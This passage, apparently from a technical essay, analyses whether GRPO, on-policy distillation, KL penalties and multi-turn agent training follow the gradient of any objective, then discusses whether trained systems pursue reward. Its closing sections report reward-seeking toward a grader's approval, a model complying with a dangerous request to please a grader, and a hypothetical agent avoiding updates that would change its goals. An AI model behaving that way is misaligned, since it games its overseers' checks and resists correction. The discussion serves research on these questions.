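The penalty's average over the current model's answers equals the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the usual penalty in preference training. But the program treats the sampled answers as fixed when it differentiates. Vojnovic and Yun showed that the result is the gradient of the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The penalty's update is therefore the gradient of an objective, but not of the divergence that the penalty estimates.

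This changes where training settles. Ordinary preference training with penalty strength $\beta$ ends at probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the model can set every answer's probability freely, GRPO instead ends at

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the answer's expected advantage under the final policy. For this to be a valid probability, $A(y)$ must be smaller than $\beta$. In large groups with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. At $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular library, $p$ must therefore exceed 0.998, however rarely the reference model was right. A penalty of that strength does little to hold back the reward.

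### Graded rewards

Many tasks have no checkable answer, so another language model grades each response, for instance from 1 to 10. With mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, GRPO's average update for one prompt in the large-group limit is $\nabla\mu/\sigma$. Its cross-derivatives agree, as a gradient's must, only if $\nabla\sigma$ is parallel to $\nabla\mu$ wherever neither is zero, so locally the spread depends only on the mean. Right-or-wrong rewards meet this condition because $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Grades of 1, 2 and 3 don't, because a model can average 2 either by always earning a 2 or by earning 1 and 3 equally often, which gives a larger spread.

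Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, proved that GRPO has no objective with grades 1, 2 and 3 and groups of two. In a group of two, the better answer has an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, however large the difference. Let $a$ be the probability of the lowest grade and $c$ that of the highest. The update, written as a direction in $(a, c)$, is

$$\big(-(1-c),\;\; 1-a\big).$$

Its cross-derivatives are $1$ and $-1$, as in the rotating field $(-y, x)$ apart from the direction of rotation. The centre of rotation is $a = c = 1$, which no policy can reach because probabilities can't add up to 2. If $a$ and $c$ are the parameters, training always lowers $a$ and raises $c$, so the average grade improves even though the update has no objective. Larger groups don't give it one, because in the limit of large groups the cross-derivatives differ by $1/\sigma^3$, which is at least 1 on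 this scale.

Grades that vary at random can make the rotation visible. Suppose the model can answer in three styles, and each style earns one of three grades with equal probability:

| Style | Possible grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A outscores B in five of the nine possible pairings, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. With groups of two, a model that mostly uses B learns to use A, then C, then B again. If the policy is a softmax with one logit per style and the steps are very small, the probabilities move in closed loops. The average grade stays at 5 throughout.

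Training with groups of two can also lower the average grade. Suppose cautious answers always earn a 5, while bold ones earn a 10 with probability 0.4 and a 4 otherwise, for an average of 6.4. The cautious answer gets the higher grade in 60 percent of mixed pairs, so training makes the model cautious. If only one parameter controls the choice, this happens even though the update is the gradient of some objective. Both problems disappear in very large groups, where the update for a single prompt is a positive multiple of the true gradient.

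Random grades occur in practice. Patel and colleagues had a language model grade each answer 16 times, and in the worst cases the grades for one answer had a standard deviation of about 4.5 on the ten-point scale.

Discarding the size of reward differences distorts the update even when rewards are not random. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely actions that earn 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient lowers the score of the middle action, because its reward of 1 is below the average of $4/3$. With groups of two, GRPO leaves that score unchanged on average, because the middle action earns more than the other action in its group as often as it earns less.

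Patel and colleagues' repair is to split a grade into yes-or-no questions, such as "at least 2" and "at least 3", and normalize each one separately. If $P_m$ is the probability of reaching grade $m$, each question contributes a function of $P_m$ times $\nabla P_m$, so the sum is a gradient. In large groups and with equally spaced grades, the objective is proportional to

$$\sum_m \arcsin\sqrt{P_m}.$$

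On a 7-billion-parameter model, one version of the method raised the average score on three benchmarks from 0.469 to 0.481. But the tested versions also normalized advantages across the batch, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge breaks the separation that the proof requires, so the result isn't evidence that having an objective helps.

A different normalizer can restore an objective in large groups. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with softmax weights, proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$ for a temperature $\tau$. The average update is then proportional to

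$$\frac{\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau}]} = \nabla\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau}].$$

It works because the numerator is the gradient of the denominator. For finite groups, Hernandez and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no single objective fits all bounded rewards.

### Dividing by length

The division by length can remove the objective even when rewards are right or wrong. Suppose one parameter, $\theta$, sets the probability $p$ of a correct answer, and another, $\phi$, sets how long answers are, whether or not they are correct. Let $m$ be the average of 1 divided by the length. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

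$$m\,\nabla p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big(m(\phi)\,p'(\theta),\;\; 0\big).$$

The first component changes with $\phi$, but the second is zero for every $\theta$. The cross-derivatives are $m'(\phi)\,p'(\theta)$ and 0, so no function has this update as its gradient. This is harmless here because $m$ is positive and only changes the speed of learning.

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, derived the general version for a method that samples one answer per prompt and compares rewards across prompts. The expected update is $m\,\nabla J + \nabla C$, where $J$ is the expected reward and $C$ is the covariance between the reward and 1 divided by the length. In the two-parameter model, $C$ is zero. Schwab proved that, on a parameter space without holes, the update is a gradient exactly when, at every point, $\nabla J$ and $\nabla m$ are parallel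 or one of them is zero. The paper cites Nota and Thomas as a precedent for updates without an objective.

The second term matters when correct and wrong answers can have different lengths. If separate parameters control the two, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages of 1 divided by the length for correct and wrong answers, the update of the length parameters is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\nabla m_+ - \nabla m_-\big).$$

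Correct answers become shorter and wrong ones longer, although length has no effect on the reward. A long wrong answer spreads its penalty over more tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this may explain part of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training, and finds the same division by answer length in several public PPO programs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with experiments in which models trained on both correct and incorrect answers with this kind of weighting wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

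Dividing by length can lower the success rate for a time. In Schwab's example, a model fails with probability 0.1 after 100 steps, succeeds with probability 0.1 after a single step, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after 100 steps. The short success counts a hundred times as much per unit of reward as the long one. Per unit of step size, a small step in the direction of the expected update raises the probability of the short success by 0.0014 and the probability of failure by 0.0003, and lowers the probability of the long success by 0.0017.

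Such a loss of reward can be temporary. In a larger artificial task, Schwab found that the length-normalized update lost reward at first but reached 0.971 after 8,192 sampled runs, while the ordinary update reached 0.955. Doubling the ordinary update's step size raised its result to 0.972, so the length-normalized update's later lead may come partly from larger steps.

*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) found that unequal weights also bias the updates to tokens that answers share. Suppose a correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400 start with the same word, and their advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. With equal weights, the two answers' contributions to the update for that word cancel. Dividing by length leaves $1/100 - 1/400 = 0.0075$, so training reinforces the word although it doesn't distinguish the two answers.

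Fontana and colleagues also examined AdamW, a variant of the optimizer Adam. It makes training nearly insensitive to the overall scale of the rewards, and its momentum can push the policy past the range that clipping is meant to enforce. But AdamW doesn't undo GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division changes the relative weights of prompts.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

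Subtracting the group mean is harmless only if an answer can't affect the rewards of the others. Some newer rewards, designed to keep a model's answers varied, don't meet this condition. With two answers per prompt, for example, a program might add the same bonus to both rewards if the answers differ. Subtracting the mean cancels the bonus, so GRPO trains the model as if there were none.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that depend on the other answers in a group of any size $n$, assuming the reward is symmetric in those answers. The true gradient credits an answer with its own reward plus its effect on the others' rewards. GRPO without division by the standard deviation multiplies that effect by $-1/(n-1)$, which rewards an answer for lowering the others' rewards. A bonus for differences between pairs of answers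 therefore gets less than half its correct weight at any group size.

For some rewards that multiply an answer's quality by its distance from the others, GRPO's update is not the gradient of any objective. When two answers differ, the better one earns the larger bonus. The difference between their bonuses moves reward from one answer to the other without changing the group's total, so it has no effect on the true gradient. It does affect GRPO's update, and Gao and colleagues show that this part of the update is a rotating field.

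Gao and colleagues proposed a correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with $n$ times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. This gives an unbiased gradient of the intended objective. They tested it on survey questions, with a reward meant to make a 9-billion-parameter model choose each option as often as people do. The squared error was 0.20 before training. GRPO with two answers per question raised it to 0.49, and Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. GRPO's update does have an objective in this task, but that objective is highest when the model always chooses the most popular option. Gao and colleagues predicted this collapse before running the experiment.

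## Language-model training that discounts or ignores later effects

Training on right-or-wrong answers usually uses $\gamma = 1$, so the missing outer discount has no effect. Other training scores each token, or each turn of a longer task, separately. Programmers often shrink the later scores or ignore them, using discount factors as low as 0.4 or even 0, which brings back the mismatched update.

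### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. A student that learns only from the teacher's text is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers itself, and the program uses the teacher's probabilities to score each token. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using this method or a close variant.

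Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post by an AI company, describes a simple version. Let $h$ be the prompt and the answer so far, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $q$ the teacher. The advantage of the next token $y$ is

$$A(h,y) = \log q(y \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h),$$

which is positive if the token is likelier under the teacher than under the student. The program treats this number as a constant and makes an ordinary policy gradient update, whose average is

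$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(h_t,y_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Thinking Machines Lab reports using a discount factor of zero, so a token gets no credit or blame for the text that follows it. In a side note, the lab calls larger values "more mathematically correct" but says they did not improve performance. The exact gradient for a discount of zero would train the student only on the first token, because its outer discount, $0^t$, is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others.

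To find what $U$ leaves out, let $D(h)$ be the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token,

$$D(h) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid h)}{q(y \mid h)},$$

which is zero only if the two models agree after $h$. Let $\rho(h)$ be the probability that the student's text passes through $h$. The divergence between whole answers is then $\sum_h \rho(h)\,D(h)$, and the direction that lowers it fastest is

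$$-\nabla\sum_h \rho(h)\,D(h) = \underbrace{-\sum_h \rho(h)\,\nabla D(h)}_{U} \;-\; \sum_h D(h)\,\nabla\rho(h).$$

The advantage depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it adds only the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero. Nota and Thomas's lemma gives the same split at $\gamma = 0$, with $-D(h)$ as the value of $h$. On-policy distillation is therefore a case of the mismatched update, and the omitted sum is the gain from shifting probability towards text on which the student agrees with the teacher.

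Fu and colleagues ask what objective on-policy distillation optimizes, and there may be none. Suppose the student opens an answer with a proof with probability $p(\theta_1)$ and otherwise with a numerical example. The parameter $\theta_1$ also determines $D_1$, the divergence at the choice of opening. A second parameter, $\theta_2$, determines $D_2$, the divergence within the proof, while the numerical example already matches the teacher's. Then

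$$U = \big(-D_1'(\theta_1),\;\; -p(\theta_1)\,D_2'(\theta_2)\big).$$

The first component of $U$ does not depend on $\theta_2$, but the second depends on $\theta_1$, because the student gets more practice at proofs if it writes more of them. The cross-derivatives are $0$ and $-p'(\theta_1)\,D_2'(\theta_2)$, so $U$ isn't the gradient of any function.

This does no damage if the student can match the teacher exactly. Each parameter lowers its own divergence, and training ends with both divergences at zero. The omitted sum is then zero too, because it multiplies every $\nabla\rho(h)$ by $D(h) = 0$. It becomes unimportant even before then, because a KL divergence shrinks with the square of the difference between student and teacher, while its gradient shrinks in proportion to the difference. Halving the difference therefore roughly halves the sum that $U$ keeps and quarters the sum that it omits.

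The result changes if the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher opens with a proof half the time, and the student's proofs can never get closer to the teacher's than $D_2 = 2$. The total divergence is then

$$p\log\frac{p}{1/2} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1/2} + 2p.$$

$U$ omits the last term and leads to $p = 1/2$, where the total is 1, while the full gradient leads to $p \approx 0.12$, where the total is about 0.57. Training with $U$ from $p \approx 0.12$ nearly doubles the divergence between whole answers.

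A programmer might still prefer to ignore the later effects if a clumsy proof is more useful than no proof. The full gradient makes the student avoid whatever it cannot imitate, and it can also favour short answers because every further token adds to the total loss.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the two approaches by distilling a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, using 7,500 mathematics prompts and four answers for each gradient estimate. The token-by-token update lowered the divergence between the two models over whole answers, but the full gradient lowered it faster. The full gradient's estimate is noisier, and Tang and Munos got the best results by reducing that noise, either by subtracting the average score of the other answers or by dropping, for each token, the scores of earlier tokens,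 which it cannot affect.

This is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that larger discount factors brought no improvement, because Tang and Munos measured the divergence, whereas Thinking Machines Lab was concerned with performance. The two experiments also used different models, which may matter. In its mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. A student of the same size can in principle match its teacher, and this one had already trained on 400,000 prompts with answers from another strong model. On-policy distillation then raised its score on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 steps. Tang and Munos's 8-billion-parameter student probably can't match its 70-billion-parameter teacher, so the omitted sum should matter more in their experiment.

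### Agents that work in several turns

Some language models work as agents that act, see the result and act again. Programmers can avoid the mismatch here too by not discounting. *EPO* (2025), for example, trains agents on household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations, with one reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$. Other papers discount once per turn.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, learns whether it works and how fast it runs, and then tries to improve it. An incorrect kernel scores 0 and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup over a standard implementation. In the main training run there were four turns for each attempt, and the reward for turn $t$ was

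$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.4,$$

where $r_i$ is the score of the $i$-th kernel. An early kernel that fails can thus still earn a reward if it leads to a good one.

Each turn then becomes a separate training sample. The program normalizes the rewards of all 64 samples for a task (16 attempts with four turns each) and computes the GRPO loss over the whole batch. Apart from GRPO's other adjustments, Kevin's training weights every turn equally, so it keeps the inner discount and omits the outer one. The exact discounted gradient would weight the four turns by 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, giving the first turn 62 percent of the total weight and the last turn 4 percent.

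This is the same omission as in the robot programs, but with a much lower discount factor. In Nota and Thomas's formula, the omitted part of the undiscounted gradient has a weight of $1-\gamma$ for every visit after the first, which is 0.01 at the usual $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.6 at the $\gamma = 0.4$ used here. Baronio and colleagues don't claim to follow the gradient of a discounted return, though, and restoring the outer discount would defeat their purpose, since the model would get almost no training in the later improvements. They judge an attempt by the speed of its fastest correct kernel, which is neither a discounted nor an undiscounted sum of rewards.

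The low discount can also discourage better first attempts, and would do so even with the exact discounted gradient. Suppose a cautious first kernel leads to scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and an ambitious one to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The ambitious start leads to a higher total score and a better best kernel. But its reward at the first turn is $0.4 + 0.32 + 0.19 \approx 0.91$, compared with 1.62 for the cautious one, so training discourages it.

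Baronio and colleagues compared discounts of 0.4 and 0.8, using either the sum or the maximum of the discounted later scores. The sum with a discount of 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns of testing, though not in the first turn. The final model and a model trained on single turns both solved 82 percent of the test tasks, but the final model's average speedup was 1.10, compared with 0.85 for the single-turn model. Every version omitted the outer discount, so these experiments didn't test its effect.

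Pooling the turns could also cause a problem when combined with GRPO's division by length. If scores are about the same in every turn, a first turn's reward is 1.62 times the typical score, while a last turn's reward equals the typical score because no turns follow it. Last turns then have negative advantages on average, so division by length would favour longer last turns, as it favours longer wrong answers. Baronio and colleagues observed that long training produced repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn and then in earlier ones. They delayed this by replacing the division by length with a constant and by limiting the size of each gradient. They did not attribute the problem to pooled turns, and the delay may have come from the limit on gradient size.

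Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs*, make a claim about a gradient that holds only without discounting. They train a controller that sends a question to one of several language models, checks the draft and either accepts it or sends it to another model. Their stated objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R'(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

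where $R'$ rewards correct decisions and charges for using the stronger models. They then write its gradient as

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ is missing, as it is in the ACKTR paper. The estimate of $Q_t$ doesn't supply it either, because its discounting restarts at every turn.

Fang and colleagues show that GRPO's update, without division by the standard deviation, is on average a constant multiple of this expression. They conclude that the average update has the same direction as the gradient of their discounted objective, but this is false in general for $\gamma$ below 1.

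The error doesn't affect their results, because they set $\gamma = 1$ in the reported runs. Their controller reached an average accuracy of 80.5 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.1 percent for the best rival method. A mild discount would have made little difference over at most three turns, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ the correct weight of the third turn would be 0.81.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

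Language-model training often penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. It has the same form as the divergence in on-policy distillation, with the reference model in place of the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a program with such a penalty needs only a one-line change to do distillation.

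The same omission therefore occurs if a program computes the penalty's gradient separately for each token. Even if each gradient is correct, together they leave out how a token changes the text that follows and how far the model has drifted on that text. Tang and Munos call the result "a partial derivative at best." A typical program gives every token full credit for a correct answer, as with $\gamma = 1$, but computes the penalty's gradient as if $\gamma$ were 0.

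The model equals the reference model at the start of training, so the omitted sum is zero, and it stays small while the two remain close. Unlike distillation, this training doesn't aim for an exact match, since the reward keeps moving the model away from the reference. The omission can therefore affect the final model, especially in a long run with a weak penalty.

### Two errors that look similar

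Tang and Munos also found a different mistake in common code. Averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers gives an estimate of its divergence from the reference model that is correct on average. The code adds this estimate to the loss and differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed. The resulting gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not keep the model close to the reference model. This happens even for single-token answers, where there are no later effects to ignore.

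GRPO's penalty formula avoids that result by accident. It adds $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$ to the log ratio to reduce noise. The added term averages zero, but its derivative has a nonzero average, which produces the gradient of the reversed divergence that Vojnovic and Yun identified. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying the term by any number $\lambda$ would leave the average estimate unchanged but change the strength of the actual penalty in proportion to $\lambda$.

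Vojnovic and Yun's analysis treats each answer as a single action. When the program applies the formula token by token, the average gradient is

$$\sum_h \rho(h)\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where $\rho(h)$ comes from the current model. The reversed divergence between whole answers would use texts from the reference model instead. Those texts don't depend on $\theta$, so the sum would then be a complete gradient. With the current model's own texts, it again omits the change in $\rho(h)$. GRPO's token-level penalty therefore contains both errors, and it need not have an objective even though the version for whole answers does.

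Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a choice among 100 options. Nothing follows the choice, so the test isolates the mistake in differentiation. Differentiating the log ratio let the divergence grow, probably through random drift. GRPO's formula reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, GRPO's formula led to the optimum for the reversed divergence rather than the intended one.

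The choice mattered less on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, where GRPO's formula and the correct token-level gradient earned about the same reward at equal divergence from the reference model. Tang and Munos suspect that the model stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of the divergence were nearly equal. Differentiating the log ratio was the least efficient version, as expected of a penalty with no average effect. GRPO's formula made little progress in the distillation from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, where the two models were far apart.

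### Reward or loss

A program can avoid both errors by subtracting the log ratio from the reward instead of differentiating it. If every token gets credit for the penalties that follow it, undiscounted, the average update is the full gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared this with three other arrangements. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

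| Penalty formula | Where the program puts it | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log ratio | reward | correct | stable |
| log ratio | loss | zero | unstable at several strengths |
| GRPO's formula | reward | biased | collapsed |
| GRPO's formula | loss, as in GRPO | biased | stable |

The collapse has a simple explanation for answers of one token. Putting GRPO's formula in the reward gives the gradient of

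$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

and training tries to make this difference small. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability. At equal probabilities the difference is 0, and at 10 and 90 percent it is about $0.37 - 0.51 = -0.14$. It falls without limit as one token becomes impossible, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference. This update has an objective, but the objective is the wrong one. Putting the same formula in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence alone. Using it in both places therefore cancels the error, and Shah and colleagues note that this recovers the correct gradient.

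The unbiased arrangement also produced models that did better on mathematics and on college-level science questions outside the training data. This is good evidence for using the correct gradient, but it doesn't show how much later effects contribute. None of the four arrangements used a correct token-level gradient that ignores only the later text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that omission from the effect of the differentiation errors. Tang and Munos's distillation experiment does separate the two effects, but it covers only one pair of models and measures divergence rather than answer quality.

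## What these results imply about what a trained system optimizes

When people say that a system trained by reinforcement learning "optimizes reward", they can mean at least three things:

- the gradient claim: the average update is the gradient of expected reward
- the improvement claim: training tends to raise expected reward
- the motive claim: the trained policy itself pursues reward, choosing actions because it expects them to bring reward

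The missing outer discount refutes the gradient claim for most code with $\gamma$ below 1. The main exceptions are tasks where actions don't affect later states. The missing discount leaves the improvement claim open, because the same kind of update reaches the best policy in Nota and Thomas's two-state task and the worst one in their shared-parameter task. The results on the missing discount don't address the motive claim, which is about how the finished policy chooses its actions.

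Training can follow an exact gradient and improve the return without producing a policy that acts for the sake of reward. On Thomas's line task with $\gamma = 1$, the update is an exact gradient and training reaches the best available return. But the trained policy is a single number, 0.495, with actions sampled around it. Nothing in the policy represents reward, so it can't choose an action in order to get reward.

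A policy can also receive less reward because it pursues reward. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction. If the test calls for refusing a dangerous request, the model loses the reward by complying to please the grader.

### No objective does not mean no goals

A trained system could have goals even if the updates that produced it were not the gradient of any objective. Whether an update is a gradient depends on how it varies across all settings of the parameters, whereas a network's behaviour depends only on its final weights. Different training processes can end at the same weights. On a round hill, for example, following the gradient leads straight to the top, and following the gradient plus a rotating field leads to the same point in a spiral. If the weights at the top were those of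 a chess program that plans towards checkmate, it would plan in the same way whichever route training had taken.

A system trained this way can even plan from the start. Suppose the agent in the two-state task works out which actions lead to the reward and takes them with probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$. The update is the same as before, so it still isn't the gradient of any function, but training makes the agent more reliable at carrying out its plan.

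The inference would also rule out goals in almost every modern neural network, because the usual optimizers don't follow gradients exactly. Adam is an example. With its averaging switched off, it moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the slope. Take the hill

$$f(x,y) = -(x^2 + xy + y^2), \qquad \nabla f = (-2x-y,\; -x-2y),$$

and follow these steps counterclockwise around the rectangle with $x$ between $-1.5$ and $-0.5$ and $y$ between 1 and 3. The $x$-step is $+1$ along the bottom and $-1$ along the top, so the two sides contribute 1 each. The $y$-step is $-1$ everywhere, so the left and right sides cancel. The total is 2, and a gradient would give 0. The steps therefore aren't the gradient of any function, even though they come from the slopes of an ordinary hill. They still climb it, because their inner product with the gradient is $|2x+y| + |x+2y|$.

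Momentum departs further from gradient ascent. It adds part of the previous step to the current one, so two runs that reach the same weights from opposite sides can leave in different directions. The step is therefore not a function of the weights alone, and the cross-derivative test can't be applied to it.

The policy that training finds depends on step size and gradient noise as well as the reward function. Near a peak with curvature $c$, gradient ascent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the peak by $1-\alpha c$ at each step. It can settle there only if $c$ is below $2/\alpha$, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. Training may therefore leave a sharp peak and settle on a broad one that is no higher. Random errors in the estimated gradient also carry the parameters off a narrow peak more easily than off a broad one. Training can thus be more likely to find one policy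 than another even when both have equal reward.

These departures also occur in supervised learning, where the loss is a well-defined function. The missing outer discount is more serious in one respect, because the mismatched update can consistently lower both the discounted and undiscounted returns, whereas Adam's sign-based steps still raise $f$ if they are small enough.

### A clear objective does not give the system that goal

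Conversely, a system trained on a clear objective may not have that objective as its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the far right of its training levels, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of to collect the coin.

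An exact gradient wouldn't have helped. Let $J_{\text{coin}}(\theta)$ be the expected reward for reaching the coin and $J_{\text{end}}(\theta)$ the expected reward for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, the two functions are equal at every $\theta$, and so are their gradients. Training on either one would therefore be identical at every step. The two rewards differ only on levels where the coin is somewhere else, and training includes none. The agent's behavior on those levels depends on which features the network learns most easily.

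### The dispute over Turner's essay

Much of the debate about the motive claim goes back to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't do both. He argues that very capable systems trained by reinforcement learning generally won't become reward optimizers, though many people expect them to. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

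In Williams's update, reward sets the size and sign of a step that changes the probability of the last action. Reward influences the system only through such steps, and Turner writes that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever makes it recognize trash and pick it up. The robot need not represent the reward at all. Turner asks why a robot early in training would learn to act on the thought that binning trash leads to reward. If the training room were blue, one could equally ask why the robot doesn't learn to care about blue walls.

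Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he added a correction that this is not true in general for policy gradients. Suppose, for example, that a robot picks up trash with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $x_1 = 1$ if trash is in view and $x_2 = 1$ if the walls are blue. At first $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so wall colour has no influence. After a rewarded pickup in a room with blue walls, the update raises both weights by the same amount, because a small increase in either would raise the probability of the pickup equally. Wall colour gains influence even though it played no part in the choice. A feature that represents the grader's likely approval would gain influence in the same way, provided the network already computes it.

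A common argument for the motive claim is that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that aim at it. Turner answers that training equally selects for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

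Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded tends to outperform one that tries to do the task, so gradient descent should select the reward-seeking policy over time. The two would earn the same reward only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which Christiano called an "extremely strong condition." Lukas Finnveden made the related point that Turner's view is less plausible if small deviations between reward and task occur throughout training.

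A simple model shows how long this selection can take. Suppose a grader rejects correct work on 5 percent of tasks. Doing the task earns 0.95 on average, and producing whatever the grader accepts earns 1. A softmax policy chooses between these two strategies and follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1. If the policy starts by choosing the second strategy 10 percent of the time, it reaches 50 percent after about 130 updates. If it starts at one time in 10,000, it needs about 100,000 updates. Christiano's argument correctly predicts the direction of change in both cases, but in the second case training may well end before the policy reaches 50 percent.

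Turner replied that training can't reinforce behaviour a system never tries. In Turner's example, an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, no update can strengthen its tendency to seek blueberries. A foresighted agent might even stay out on purpose, because eating the blueberry would change what it pursues. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the larger reward, and would seek it. Turner answered that people recognized vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about the brain's reward circuits, and suggested that an AI could likewise foresee such a change and avoid it. Turner also expects such systems to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value.

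Turner's point about exploration doesn't depend on foresight. The table-based agent was only a list of probabilities, and it got stuck in the same way when it stopped entering the room with the better reward. Turner also uses this point against theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy, which require the system to keep trying everything. Turner remarks that a person who learned this way would end up crossing the world to take drugs. Wang and colleagues' theorem about tables similarly requires every state to be a possible starting state.

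Whether that theorem makes a trained policy a reward optimizer depends on the definition. Turner's definition concerns choices and doesn't require the agent to represent reward. Suppose a table-based policy trains in a world with a button that gives more reward than any task, and every state can be a starting state. Training will make the policy press the button, so it is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, although it stores only action probabilities. The improvement claim can thus settle the behavioural version of the motive claim when the training data cover every situation, but not for situations outside training.

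Other commenters mostly wanted a weaker conclusion. Steve Byrnes preferred to say that the agent won't "necessarily" try to maximize reward. Richard Ngo agreed with the basic idea but thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and exaggerated how many people were making the mistake. A follow-up post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, narrows the claim to say that current methods don't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. A commenter there separated several readings of Turner's thesis. It might be about maximizing the reward function the system trained on or the number its reward module produces. "Maximize" might mean explicitly valuing something or merely acting as if one did. The thesis might also cover only current systems or include much larger ones.

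The missing outer discount doesn't settle this dispute. Christiano describes deep reinforcement learning as usually following an estimate of the reward's gradient, which isn't strictly true of most code with $\gamma$ below 1. But his argument depends only on the improvement claim, that training favors policies with more reward. Training does the opposite in the shared-parameter task, so anyone making the argument has to show that the claim holds for the training in question. The missing factor doesn't strengthen Turner's argument, which would apply just as well to an exact gradient.

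The follow-up post also identifies a second kind of selection, in which researchers keep methods because they produce high reward. Programmers dropped the outer discount for this reason. Reward can therefore influence the choice of algorithm even when the algorithm's update is not the gradient of any objective. This gives the improvement claim some support on the kinds of tasks that researchers test, but very little on tasks unlike them.

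### What becomes of the base objective
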